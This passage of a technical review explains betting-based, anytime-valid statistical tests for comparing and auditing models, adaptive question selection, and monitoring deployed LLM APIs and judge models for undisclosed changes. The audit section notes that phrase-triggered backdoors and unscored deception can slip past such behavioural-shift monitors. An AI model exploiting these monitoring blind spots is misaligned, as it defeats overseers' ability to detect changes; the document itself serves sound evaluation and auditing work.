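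The method was cautious in simulations. With 49 forecasters, one of them ideal, the set still held 8.4 forecasters on average after 1,000 outcomes. It never excluded the ideal forecaster in 1,000 runs, although the permitted error rate was up to 10%. Hansen's original method, recalculated as the data arrived, kept smaller sets but excluded the best forecaster at some point in about 20% of runs.

The first case study covers six models that forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States from June 2020 to March 2024. Arnold and colleagues used the strong meaning, since policymakers need forecasts that are reliable every week. They scored forecasts of four quantiles, ranging from 10% to 70%. Two ensembles, which combine the predictions of other models, stayed in the set for the whole period at all four quantiles. An epidemiological model called PSI-draft dropped out earlier than a naive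 baseline that expected next week's deaths to equal this week's. One of the ensembles used only the ten best recent models and was meant to improve on the other, but there was never enough evidence to tell which was better.

The wind-gust study shows why the third meaning is useful. It compares the German weather service's raw forecasts with eight ways of correcting them, at 166 stations from 2016 to 2023. The service substantially changed its weather model three times in those years, while the corrections relied on data from before 2016. When results were averaged over all stations, two neural networks stayed in the set throughout, and the raw forecasts left first.

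Results were less stable at individual stations. At 55 of them, methods that had dropped out came back late in the period, often after the last change to the weather model in February 2021. At another 55, at least one method repeatedly dropped out and came back. At the Kiel lighthouse, three methods were excluded for long periods and then became competitive again, so a test at the end of the period could have missed their earlier weakness. These returns would not have shown up under the strong and uniformly weak meanings, because under them a model that fails once can't qualify again. The 10% error limit applies to each station separately, so up to 17 of the 166 sets could be wrong at some point.

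### Pooling evidence from separate questions

Averaging is safe when comparisons share questions, but it wastes evidence when they don't. Dubey and Huo study a fixed family of hypotheses whose data come from independent streams, such as groups of patients with different diseases or separate parts of a benchmark. The evaluator could multiply the wealths across streams or average them. Multiplying is best if every null hypothesis is false and averaging is best if only one is, but the evaluator usually doesn't know which case applies.

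Dubey and Huo instead average the products over every possible group of streams. For three streams with wealths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the pooled evidence is

w₁(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + w₂(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + w₃x₁x₂x₃

Their default weights for three streams are 0.260, 0.068 and 0.018. This gives a reasonable result in both cases:

| Wealth in the three streams | Average | Product | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 125 | 11.2 |
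| 15, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

If ten streams each have a wealth of 5, the pooled evidence is 20.5. The evaluator can then reject the claim that all ten null hypotheses are true, although each stream alone is well below the threshold of 20.

That shows only that at least one hypothesis is false. To identify which ones are false, Dubey and Huo use closed testing, which rejects a hypothesis once the method has rejected every group that contains it, including the hypothesis on its own. Each stream must therefore still reach a wealth of 20 by itself, and pooling can at most remove the higher cutoff for testing ten at once. If all ten streams reach 30, closed testing rejects every hypothesis, while Bonferroni, with a cutoff of 200, rejects none.

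The language-model test replays answers to HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible ending for a short scene. It compares GPT-Neo 1.3B with the much smaller GPT-Neo 125M, and GPT-2 large with GPT-2 medium. The questions form ten strata, or groups, of 161 each, and each stratum has its own hypothesis. Dubey and Huo use the replay to illustrate both benefits: faster evidence that a difference exists somewhere, and a smaller penalty for identifying which strata differ. Nobody knows in which strata the null hypothesis is true, so the replay can't measure the method's error rate.

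A rough calculation suggests how much pooling can help with strata of this size. Suppose every stratum resembles the earlier example, with a six-point lead and 20% of questions discordant. Testing one stratum alone would take about 330 questions, twice as many as it has. Pooling requires a wealth of only about 5 in each of the ten strata, which takes about 175 questions per stratum at the average growth rate. An evaluator who knew in advance that the lead existed in all ten could multiply the wealths and finish after about 33 questions per stratum, a tenth of what one stratum alone would take. Pooling comes close to that tenfold reduction only when the tolerated error rate is extremely small.

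Dubey and Huo measured the savings more directly in 41 simulated versions of a clinical trial with ten groups of up to 31 patients. To reach its first correct rejection, their method needed a median of 31% fewer patient outcomes than a Bonferroni rule with planned interim checks. Part of this saving probably comes from the fixed number of patients, which allows lower cutoffs. The baseline method also requires independent streams, so an evaluator can use it for separate sets of questions but not for the 190 pairs on a leaderboard where every model answers the same questions.

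## What if the evaluator chooses the questions along the way?

Some questions are more informative than others. If every earlier model has answered a question correctly, the new one almost certainly will too, and paying an expert to grade its answer is of little use. An evaluator may therefore want to look at the results so far before choosing the next question. Kuang and Xia use the results so far to choose which models answer each question, and they need no correction because the question itself is still drawn at random. Choosing the questions does require a correction, because it changes the population that the results describe.

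### How the bias arises

Suppose 80% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 20% are hard. Model B trails model A by 4 points on the easy questions and leads by 10 on the hard ones, so over the whole benchmark B trails by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points. The evaluator notices that the models disagree more often on the hard questions and starts asking them half of the time. B now leads by an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points on the questions asked. A gambler who bets on B with a small stake will eventually reach a wealth of 20, even though B is worse on the whole benchmark. Asking more questions this way will strengthen the evidence for the wrong conclusion.

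The remedy is to weight each result by how likely the evaluator was to choose that question. If the benchmark has N questions and the evaluator picks question i with probability qᵢ, the bet becomes

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ × dᵢ/(N qᵢ))

For any positive probabilities qᵢ, the expected value of dᵢ/(N qᵢ) is B's average lead over the whole benchmark, because Σ qᵢ × dᵢ/(N qᵢ) = Σ dᵢ/N. In the example, hard questions get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and easy ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. B's average weighted lead is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.6 × 4 = −1.2 points, the same as its lead over the whole benchmark, so the bet no longer has an expected profit.

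The evaluator may change each question's probability of being drawn after every result, but has to fix these probabilities before drawing the next question. The draw also has to be random, because a rule that always picks the most informative question gives all the others a probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for questions that are never drawn.

### Why rare questions limit every stake

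Wealth must never fall below zero, so the stake can be at most 1 divided by the largest weight. If the evaluator asks hard questions 90% of the time, an easy question has a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the stake can be at most 0.125. The same limit applies to hard questions, which have a weight of only 0.22, so a win on one raises wealth by less than 3%.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, prove the corresponding result for examples that arrive one at a time, when the evaluator decides whether to pay for each label. The evaluator can use this to show that a safety filter lets harmful text through at a rate below some limit θ. Each output is chosen for labelling with some probability q, and the evaluator counts it as 1/q if it is labelled harmful and 0 otherwise. The largest permitted stake is 1/(1/q_min − θ), where q_min is the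 smallest labelling probability.

Suppose θ is 10% and none of the outputs is harmful. An evaluator who labels everything can use a stake of 1.11 and reaches 20 after 29 outputs. If the smallest labeling probability is 5%, the stake can be at most 0.05, and reaching 20 takes about 600 outputs. An evaluator who labels 5% of all outputs at random still needs only about 30 labels. But one who labels suspicious outputs much more often, and 30% of outputs overall, needs about 180.

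### Predictions from earlier models' answers

An organisation that has run many models on the same benchmark can predict many of the next model's answers. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, describe every past model and every question by a short list of numbers, fitted so that a model is likely to answer correctly when its list matches the question's. After each answer from the new model, they update its list and calculate

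φ = (average prediction over all N questions) + (z − p)/(N q)

Here z is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not, p is the prediction for that question, and q is the probability of choosing it. On average, the second term cancels the predictions' average error, so the average of φ is the model's true accuracy, however bad the predictions are. Better predictions make φ vary less.

If the predictions were exactly right, the best rule would choose questions in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prediction. A question with a prediction of 0.5 would come up about five times as often as one with a prediction of 0.99. Wu and colleagues mix this rule with one favouring the questions that reveal the most about the new model, and spread 5% of the probability evenly over all questions.

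Tests of the method used recorded answers from about 4,400 models, with the older half as history and the newer half as new models. With the full history, the intervals were as narrow as uniform sampling would give with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions were as informative as about 7,500 sampled uniformly. The intervals were also better than those of the strongest rival method by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, but most of that advantage disappeared when only 0.1% of the history was available.

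The intervals are valid only for a number of questions chosen in advance. They also rely on the bell curve, so the 95% figure is approximate, though their actual coverage was within one percentage point of 95% even in the smallest runs. Wu and colleagues calculated that a simple exact interval would be useless, with a half-width of 1.57 after 1,200 questions, when accuracy can only lie between 0 and 1. The cause is again the largest weight, which can reach 20 when 5% of the probability is spread evenly, and 20 × √(2 log 40/1,200) = 1.57.

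### Two ways to bet on the predictions

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same predictions to build a confidence sequence, with a separate game against each possible accuracy m. It compares two kinds of bet.

Suppose a benchmark has two questions, with predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, and the evaluator is equally likely to ask either. The predicted accuracy is 0.7, and the gambler bets against an accuracy of 0.6. The first method, reverse information projection, adjusts the predictions as little as possible to make them average 0.6, which gives 0.82 and 0.38. It then multiplies the gambler's wealth by the original probability of the answer divided by the adjusted probability. The second method multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(φ − m).

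| Answer | Projection | Bet on φ with a stake of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First question, right | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| First question, wrong | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Second question, right | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Second question, wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both bets are fair for every pair of true chances that averages 0.6. The projection grows fastest if the predictions are exactly right, but wrong predictions affect it more than the bet on φ, because they directly reduce its expected growth and only make φ noisier. Small selection probabilities are worse for the bet on φ. In the example, its stake can be as high as 0.63 with even selection, but only 0.09 if one of the questions has a 5% chance of coming up.

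Hsu and Shekhar also derive a rule for choosing questions. The interval shrinks when the gambler rejects values at its two ends, and the best questions for rejecting one end are usually not the best for rejecting the other. The rule therefore sets the sampling probabilities to maximise the slower of the two growth rates. They also tried mixing this rule with uniform sampling and with questions that improve the predictions.

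In simulations with 500 questions, no rule was best for every kind of new model. Uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules, and combined with the bet on φ, it was competitive in all five settings. Even when the gambler knew the true chance of a right answer on every question, the bet on φ was much slower with the growth rule than with uniform sampling. The evidence is preliminary because the new models were synthetic, with 16 runs per setting. The code also tests only a grid of 200 to 400 possible accuracies, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut does not give a valid confidence sequence in general.

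This is consistent with the fivefold saving Wu and colleagues found, because their uniform baseline used no predictions, whereas Hsu and Shekhar's uniform sampling still benefits from them through φ. Wu and colleagues also used an interval based on the bell curve, which has no stake that a rarely sampled question could limit. Uniform sampling with good predictions seems the sensible starting point for an evaluator who wants an exact guarantee at every moment.

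Adaptive selection looks more useful in *CELEUS* (2026), a method with an anytime-valid guarantee that never asks the same question twice. It uses true scores for the graded answers and predictions for the rest, and it favours questions where it expects the predictions to be most wrong. It reached the required precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than rival methods. When the models under test were large, predictions from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reduced grading by 10% to 23% compared with using no predictions. The method saves only on grading, because it first collects the tested model's answers to every question. A claim about new questions also needs an extra margin that depends only on the size of the benchmark. With 10,000 questions and half of the 5% error rate reserved for this step, the margin is 1.5 points on each side.

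### Choosing a mix of question types

Evaluators often want to know which model is better for a target mix of tasks, such as the one their users bring. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares two designs for this. In the pooled design, the evaluator draws each type of question in proportion to its share of the target mix and runs a single bet on all the results. In the stratified design, the evaluator keeps a separate confidence sequence for each type, then adds them up, weighting each by its type's share of the target mix.

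The stratified design is much slower. Its J sequences need a Bonferroni correction, and their widths add up. With J equally common types, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one, so a test takes on the order of J times as many questions. Hait simulated four types that made up 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the mix, with an overall lead of 7.3 points:

| Design | Median number of questions |
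|---|---|
| Stratified, best of six ways to divide the questions | 4,520 |
| Pooled, in the target proportions | 965 |
| Pooled, asking the noisier types more often | 765 |

The choice of design mattered far more than how the evaluator divided the questions, since the six stratified medians ranged only from 4,520 to 5,280. An evaluator who asks noisier types of question more often must weight each result by the type's target share divided by its selection probability. The largest weight here was 1.54, and the extra variety helped. But in a replay of real evaluation data, the same rule did worse than sampling in the target proportions.

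The separate sequences are worthwhile if the evaluator has to report results for each type or might change the mix later. An evaluator with a short list of possible mixes can instead draw one sample and weight it for each mix. Suppose one mix is 80% English and 20% French and the other is half and half. Sampling English 62% of the time and French 38% keeps the largest weight to about 1.3, the lowest possible for these two mixes. To show that B is better under both, the evaluator runs one bet per mix and waits until both reach 20. This needs no correction for running two tests, because a false announcement would require the bet for a mix under which B is not better to reach 20.

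### Searching for a weak spot

A model with a good average score can still do badly on a particular group of questions. People who look for such groups often examine only 10 to 50 cases, choose each one after seeing the last, and have no selection probabilities from which to compute weights. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a search can still support a valid test if the claim being tested is not about an average.

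They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the total, 5% in their experiments, and on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold, say 85%. They then test two opposed null hypotheses:

- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that, within a budget of m answers, the auditor will find failing groups and from then on choose only those.

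Before each answer, the auditor names a group and draws a question at random from it. If the model's null hypothesis is true, the model is right at least 85% of the time in every group the auditor may name. So a bet on wrong answers has no expected profit, however the auditor picked the group, and needs no weights. An auditor who bets as if the accuracy were 50% multiplies wealth by 0.5/0.85 = 0.59 after a right answer and by 0.5/0.15 = 3.33 after a wrong one. If the accuracy in the group is 50%, wealth reaches 20 after about nine answers.

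The same idea would work for two models. If the null hypothesis is that B is at least as good as A in every sizeable group, the auditor can search freely for a group where B is worse and bet on A there.

Testing the auditor's null hypothesis takes longer. The gambler now bets that the chosen groups meet the threshold, starting with answer number m. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then no valid test can pass the model with a probability above the tolerated error rate, even if the model deserves to pass, because an auditor who has found no failing group could still find one with the next question. With a threshold of 85%, a right answer multiplies wealth by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so passing takes at least 19 right answers from answer m on. With a budget of 40, the earliest possible pass comes at the 58th answer.

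A pass shows only that the auditor had not settled on failing groups by the end of the budget. The model may have no failing groups, or the auditor may have missed one. In the second case both null hypotheses are false, so the pass is not a statistical error, but a reader could easily take it as proof that the model is reliable. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass means the model has no failure mode if the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that it is certain to end up choosing failing groups whenever one exists. This result holds only in the limit of a large budget, so someone still has to judge whether 40 answers are enough for a particular auditor.

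The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. The simulated models were weak in chemistry to varying degrees or had no weak spot. The adaptive auditor trained small neural networks on the text of the questions to predict where the model would fail, and asked questions from the 5% with the highest predicted failure rates. The most powerful betting strategy estimated the failure rate from the answers so far and divided its money among many possible starting times, because the auditor needs time to find the weak group.

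Zhou and colleagues report that an audit can reach a rigorous conclusion with as few as 20 answers, but finishing that quickly requires a very good auditor. An auditor who knew the weak group from the start exposed it after 15 to 25 answers, and every auditor without that knowledge did worse. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed models that had a failure mode. No method reported a failure mode when the model had none, and the better auditors needed more answers to pass such a model because they kept finding its hardest questions.

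The second experiment used real errors from a language-model system that had extracted facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from 81 clinical notes, in 28 categories. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and was below the 83% threshold in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor saw only the text but learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The same kind of bet again had the most power.

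An auditor without existing questions may have to write them or generate them with a language model. The conclusions then apply to the mix of questions the auditor tends to produce. The auditor may find a failure in a group that makes up much less than 5% of real use, and a pass does not cover kinds of question the auditor never thinks to write.

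## Has a model in use changed?

People who use a model through an online service often want to know whether it is still the one they tested. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints (models offered by particular companies) over more than four months. The checks found 37 likely changes at seven providers, or almost one per endpoint per year, and many were undisclosed. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a provider might fine-tune the model, store its parameters less precisely to save money, or edit the hidden instructions it receives. The documents and tools that a system relies on can also change, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Outputs, like preference votes, keep arriving with no planned end, which rules out a fixed-sample test.

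### Telling old outputs from new ones

The null hypothesis is that new outputs follow the same probability distribution as old ones. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, test it with a game in which each round produces one old and one new output. Before seeing them, the bettor chooses a function g that gives every possible output a number between −½ and ½, with high numbers for outputs that look new. Wealth then changes as follows:

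Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(gₙ(new) − gₙ(old)))

If the model has not changed, the two outputs are interchangeable, so the difference averages zero and the bet is fair for any g. If it has changed, betting with a function that scores new outputs higher on average makes money.

Suppose g gives ½ to refusals and −½ to everything else, and the refusal rate has risen from 10% to 30%. If the outputs are independent, only the new output is a refusal in 27% of pairs, and only the old output is in 7%. This is the same bet as the one on discordant questions, with refusals in place of right answers. The ideal stake is 0.59, and wealth reaches 20 after about 48 pairs.

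The bettor usually doesn't know what has changed, so they have to learn g from earlier pairs. They must bet on each pair before using it for training. In *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023), g is a classifier that guesses whether an output is old or new, and the stake adapts to how good its guesses are. Without that adjustment, the bettor could stake too much on an overconfident classifier and lose money even if most of its guesses were right.

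If the old version is no longer available, the bettor needs a stock of its saved outputs and should use each one only once.

### The behavioural-shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapt this game to language models. They have two users in mind: a developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning altered unrelated behaviour, and a regulator who wants to check that a service still matches the model it certified. The audit needs only the models' answers:

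1. The auditor sends the same prompt to the baseline model and the current one.
2. A behaviour function scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Call the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′.
3. A neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, turns the two scores into a betting factor, (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε). The values of φ stay strictly between −½ and ½, so the factor is always positive.
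4. The auditor multiplies the wealth by this factor. If wealth reaches 20, the auditor reports a change and stops. Otherwise the auditor retrains the network and sends the next prompt.

The number ε is the largest distance between two versions that the test tolerates. Richter and colleagues measure this distance as the largest average gap, φ(b) − φ(b′), that any permitted network could produce. If the distance is at most ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1, so the usual 5% limit on false positives applies. With ε = 0, any change in the scores exceeds the tolerance.

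Tolerance makes the test slower. At ε = 0.076, the highest value tested, wealth falls by 7% on every prompt where the network gives both scores the same value. A change only slightly larger than ε may never trigger an alarm, because log wealth grows more slowly than the average gap.

| What the audit compared | Tolerance ε | Size of the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B with versions whose safety training had been removed (ten of each) | 0 | 48 runs per version, up to 2,000 prompts | almost 80% detection even for the versions closest to the original |
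| The same three models with themselves, using different random seeds | 0 | 24 runs, up to 4,000 prompts | false positives below 5% |
| Llama 3 8B with versions fine-tuned on five groups of unrelated tasks | 0.0038 to 0.076 | 24 runs, up to 4,000 prompts | every version detected at low tolerances, few at high ones |
| Translations by Llama 3 8B and by Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model | 0.0072 | 32 runs | nearly all detected within 100 prompts |

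The first three rows concern toxicity. Richter and colleagues set the tolerances by measuring differences that an auditor might accept. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings shifted it by a distance of 0.0038, and adding worked examples to its translation prompts shifted it by about 0.0072. In the third experiment, the most toxic version had been fine-tuned on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a version that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less.

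For one of the fine-tuned models, the audit raised three false alarms in 24 runs (12.5%) at two of the tolerances. This isn't strong evidence against the guarantee, because a test with a true false positive rate of 5% would raise three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time, and the distances that define a false alarm were estimates.

These results are from 2024 and cover open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the few hundred prompts that were often enough may not be enough for current systems. The audit is also poorly suited to changes that affect very few prompts, such as a backdoor that one phrase activates. It also needs a reliable score for the behaviour being tested, and Richter and colleagues note that scoring deception reliably is still an open problem.

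### When the grader changes

The audit assumes that the scoring function stays the same. Many teams score their products with another language model, called a judge, and the judge's provider may update it without notice. A fall in the scores could then come from a worse product or a stricter judge.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors, a fixed set of 200 items that people have already rated, to tell whether the product or its judge has changed. After every five ordinary items, the current judge rates a randomly chosen anchor again. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones changes, the judge has changed. One set of bets tests for falling product scores and another tests for a change in this gap. If the gap bets raise an alarm first, or soon enough after the product bets do, the verdict is that the judge changed.

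Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300, using 60 runs per setting and a 10% error limit. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised most average ratings by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bets detected the switch in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, with median delays of 498 and 555 items. When nothing had changed, they raised a false alarm in 3% of runs. A z-test repeated after every new anchor rating, which Li describes as standard industry practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on the assistant answers.

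A stricter judge is the harder test because a more lenient one cannot make the product look worse. Li changed the judge's instructions to make it harsher, sometimes while also making the product worse. The method correctly identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. Too few anchors can reverse the verdict. With 50 anchors and one rating every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

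### Why a long quiet period delays the alarm

A gambler who bets while nothing has changed tends to lose money, and has to win it back after a change. Suppose the gambler stakes 0.3 of current wealth on each discordant result and ignores the others. The new version wins half of the discordant results before the change and 65% afterwards. If the change comes at the start, wealth reaches 20 after about 66 results. If it comes after 200 results, wealth has typically fallen to 0.00008, and reaching 20 takes about 270 more results. If it comes after 1,000, reaching 20 takes about 1,100 more.

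A learned stake shrinks before the change and loses less, but later changes still take longer to detect. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) bet against the claim that a deployed model's error rate is below a limit in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. Their worst-case detection delay grows in proportion to the time before the change. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) measured the effect for an earlier betting method that compares new inputs with a fixed reference set. When a score's average moved by one standard deviation, the median delay was 24 observations for an immediate change and 216 for a change after 4,000 observations.

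Their solution divides the starting money among an endless series of gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each holds its share until its starting time, so the gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares must add up to 1, so late starters get very little. Gambler 4,001 gets about 2.5 millionths of the money and must multiply that by 8 million to reach 20 without the others. Because each bet multiplies a gambler's wealth, that takes only about five times as long as growing from 1 to 20.

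After 4,000 observations with no change, this method detected 90% of the changes within 72 observations, while the earlier method needed 245. In a test with 1,000 reference images, where corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 observations for this method and 245 for the earlier one. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within its limit because the total starting money is still 1. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under this guarantee, the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even for a detector that knows the distributions before and after it.

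### Fresh money after every result

An evaluator can avoid this growth by accepting a different guarantee. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a new gambler a full unit of money at every step and add up what all the gamblers hold. If they all make the same bet, the total M is easy to update:

Mₙ = (Mₙ₋₁ + 1) × (factor for result n)

The evaluator raises an alarm when M reaches a cutoff, say 1,000. If nothing has changed, no gambler expects to make a profit, so the expected total when the evaluator stops is at most the expected number of results by then. An alarm requires a total of at least 1,000, so a false alarm takes at least 1,000 results on average. This average is called the average run length.

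In the example above, the gambler who starts just after the change needs about 150 results to reach 1,000, whether the model had been unchanged for 200 results or a million. But a false alarm will usually happen eventually. Even if the gamblers never bet, their total reaches 1,000 after 1,000 results. The evaluator can instead track only the richest gambler, so that gamblers who never bet don't trigger an alarm, but at the same cutoff this alarm never comes earlier than one based on the total.

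This guarantee suits a team that can investigate an alarm with little effort and then restart the monitor. A regulator who might publicly accuse a provider of changing a certified model probably needs the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and should accept the longer delay in detecting a change.

Both kinds of monitor need a reference for what unchanged outputs look like. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, work with a single stream of text or images and as few as 30 saved examples from before the change. A classifier learns what seems to have changed, and the bet compares its score for each new output with its average score on the examples. Because that average is an estimate, the guarantee on the average run length is exact only in the limit of a large set of examples, though it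 held with 30 in their simulations.

Liu and colleagues choose a stricter remedy, deducting from each bet an allowance for possible error in the reference set. With a standard 95% error band, this allowance corresponds to 4 percentage points for a set of 1,000 examples and 25 points for a set of 30, so a very small set could reveal only very large changes.

Zhou and colleagues also tried their method on AI-drafted clinical notes from a rheumatology department, covering 60 days before and after a known model update. All the learned monitors detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One of them used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes and their edits. Its questions showed that doctors restructured drafts and deleted unnecessary text less often after the update, which agreed with what many rheumatologists had reported.

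### What a failure to reject means

If wealth never reaches the cutoff, the model may be unchanged. It may also have changed in a way that the score doesn't capture, or too recently for the gambler to have recovered earlier losses. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a study of when teams can release updates based on offline tests, simulated a harmful drift that one monitor detected in only 1.7% of runs. Allowing a tolerance doesn't solve this problem, because failing to reject "the difference is at most ε" doesn't show that the difference is at most ε.

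A confidence sequence is more informative because it shows how large a change the data still allow. Suppose a long record puts the old version's accuracy at 70%, and the new version gets 14 of 20 questions right. A bet against "still 70%" gives no evidence of a change, but the confidence sequence from earlier runs from 37% to 92%, so accuracy could have fallen by as much as 33 points. With 700 right out of 1,000, the sequence runs from 65% to 75%, which rules out a fall of more than five points.

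That interval assumes the new version's accuracy stayed constant during the test. If it varied, the evaluator can use constant stakes to get an interval for its average accuracy so far, but recent changes barely affect that average. A drop from 70% to 50% over the last 50 of 1,000 questions lowers it by one percentage point.

For changes that no single average captures, Shekhar and Ramdas point to Tudor Manole and Aaditya Ramdas's confidence sequences for the distance between two whole distributions. These sequences can bound the overall change, but when used as tests, they were slower to detect a difference than the betting method in some of Shekhar and Ramdas's experiments.

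An evaluator can also reverse the bet to try to prove that the error rate is below a limit. Timans and colleagues point out that a successful result applies to future outputs only if the distribution stays fixed, which a team monitoring a model for changes can't assume.

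## How does betting compare with fixed-size tests and planned interim checks?

A betting test keeps its guarantee at every moment, and the evaluator pays for this with a lower chance of detecting a real difference by any particular moment. Suppose again that model B wins 65% of the questions on which it and model A disagree. A one-sided fixed-sample test at the 5% level needs about 67 of these discordant questions for 80% power:

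n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.477) / 0.15)² ≈ 67

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve cutoffs for a 5% error rate and 80% power. The standard deviation of a single win-or-loss result is 0.5 if B wins half the time and 0.477 if it wins 65% of the time. The 0.15 is the difference between those two win rates. An exact calculation, using whole numbers of wins, gives 69 questions, of which B has to win at least 42.

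With the ideal stake of 0.3, the gambler reaches a wealth of 20 after about 68 discordant questions on average, almost the same as the 67 that give the fixed-sample test an 80% chance of success. But the runs vary a lot. Log wealth after n results has an average of 0.0457n and a standard deviation of about 0.295√n. After 100 results these are 4.57 and 2.95, so about 70% of runs have a wealth of at least 20. Roughly another 11% reached 20 earlier and then fell back below it. The gambler therefore needs about 100 discordant questions for an 80% chance of success. Half of the runs reach 20 within about 53 questions, and one in ten takes more than 130.

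These figures assume the gambler knows the ideal stake. A gambler who spreads the money evenly over all stakes needs roughly 140 questions for the same 80% chance. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, compare tests on 100 bell-curve measurements whose average lies 0.3 standard deviations above zero. The fixed-sample test rejects 91% of the time, a likelihood-ratio bet based on the true average 79%, and a bet that has to learn the average from the data 47%. In experiments from *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2024), which tests whether data follow a given distribution, the fixed-sample test also rejected more often than the betting test at any given sample size. But with 50 observations, the fixed-sample test rejected every time in one setting and only about 80% of the time in another. With the betting test, data collection could continue, and the test eventually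 rejected in every run.

### Checks planned in advance

Medical researchers have long used a compromise called a group sequential test. They plan a maximum sample and a number of interim checks, and make each check strict enough to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Stuart Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every check, a p-value of about 0.017 when there are five equally spaced checks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's design starts very strict and relaxes, from below 0.0001 at the first of five checks to about 0.04 at the last. It raises the maximum sample by only about 3% over a fixed-size test, compared with 25% for Pocock's, but it rarely stops at the first checks.

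The table compares the approaches for the same two models. Each approach has a false positive rate of at most 5% and a power of about 80%. The figures are approximate numbers of discordant questions.

| Test | Average if B wins 65% | Average if the models are equal | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Pocock's design, five checks | 53 | 82 | 84 |
| Wald's sequential test | 42 | 28 | none |
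| Betting at the ideal stake, giving up after 100 | 58 | 98 | 100 |

Wald's test uses the fewest questions on average because it also stops when the evidence favours the null hypothesis, but you have to choose in advance which win share it looks for. Pocock's test and the betting test both need fewer questions than a fixed-size test when B is better, and more when it isn't.

An evaluator using a group sequential test may stop early for any reason, because stopping without a rejection can't produce a false positive. However, the evaluator can't add questions past the planned maximum. If the p-value at the fifth and final check is 0.03, the error allowance is used up and the evaluator has to accept an inconclusive result. A gambler with a wealth of 15 can keep betting. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), many experimenters don't set a sample size because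 they haven't yet decided what they need or can afford, so a group sequential test doesn't suit them.

Arviv and colleagues apply Pocock's approach to recorded results of 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The benchmark has 14,400 questions from six datasets. They check the results after 600 questions and then after every further 100, assuming that the questions are independent and average scores follow a bell curve.

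| Stopping rule for a single model's score | Share of the benchmark used |
|---|---|
| Interval of ±3 points | about 15% |
| Interval of ±2.5 points | 20% |
| Interval of ±2 points | about 30% |
| Interval of ±1.5 points | about half |
| Extra questions barely narrow the interval | 56% |

The last rule uses 44% fewer questions and widens the interval by only 0.132 points. Extra questions help little because the overall score weights all six datasets equally. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small, noisy datasets, and thousands more questions from the large ones hardly reduce it.

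The 80% saving comes mostly from accepting a wider interval. A fixed sample of the same size would have given a slightly narrower interval than the sequential procedure did. The sequential procedure helps because it finds the right sample size for each model without the evaluator having to guess how noisy the scores will be. Evaluators who do guess often choose 1,000 questions or fewer, which here gives intervals wider than ±5.5 points.

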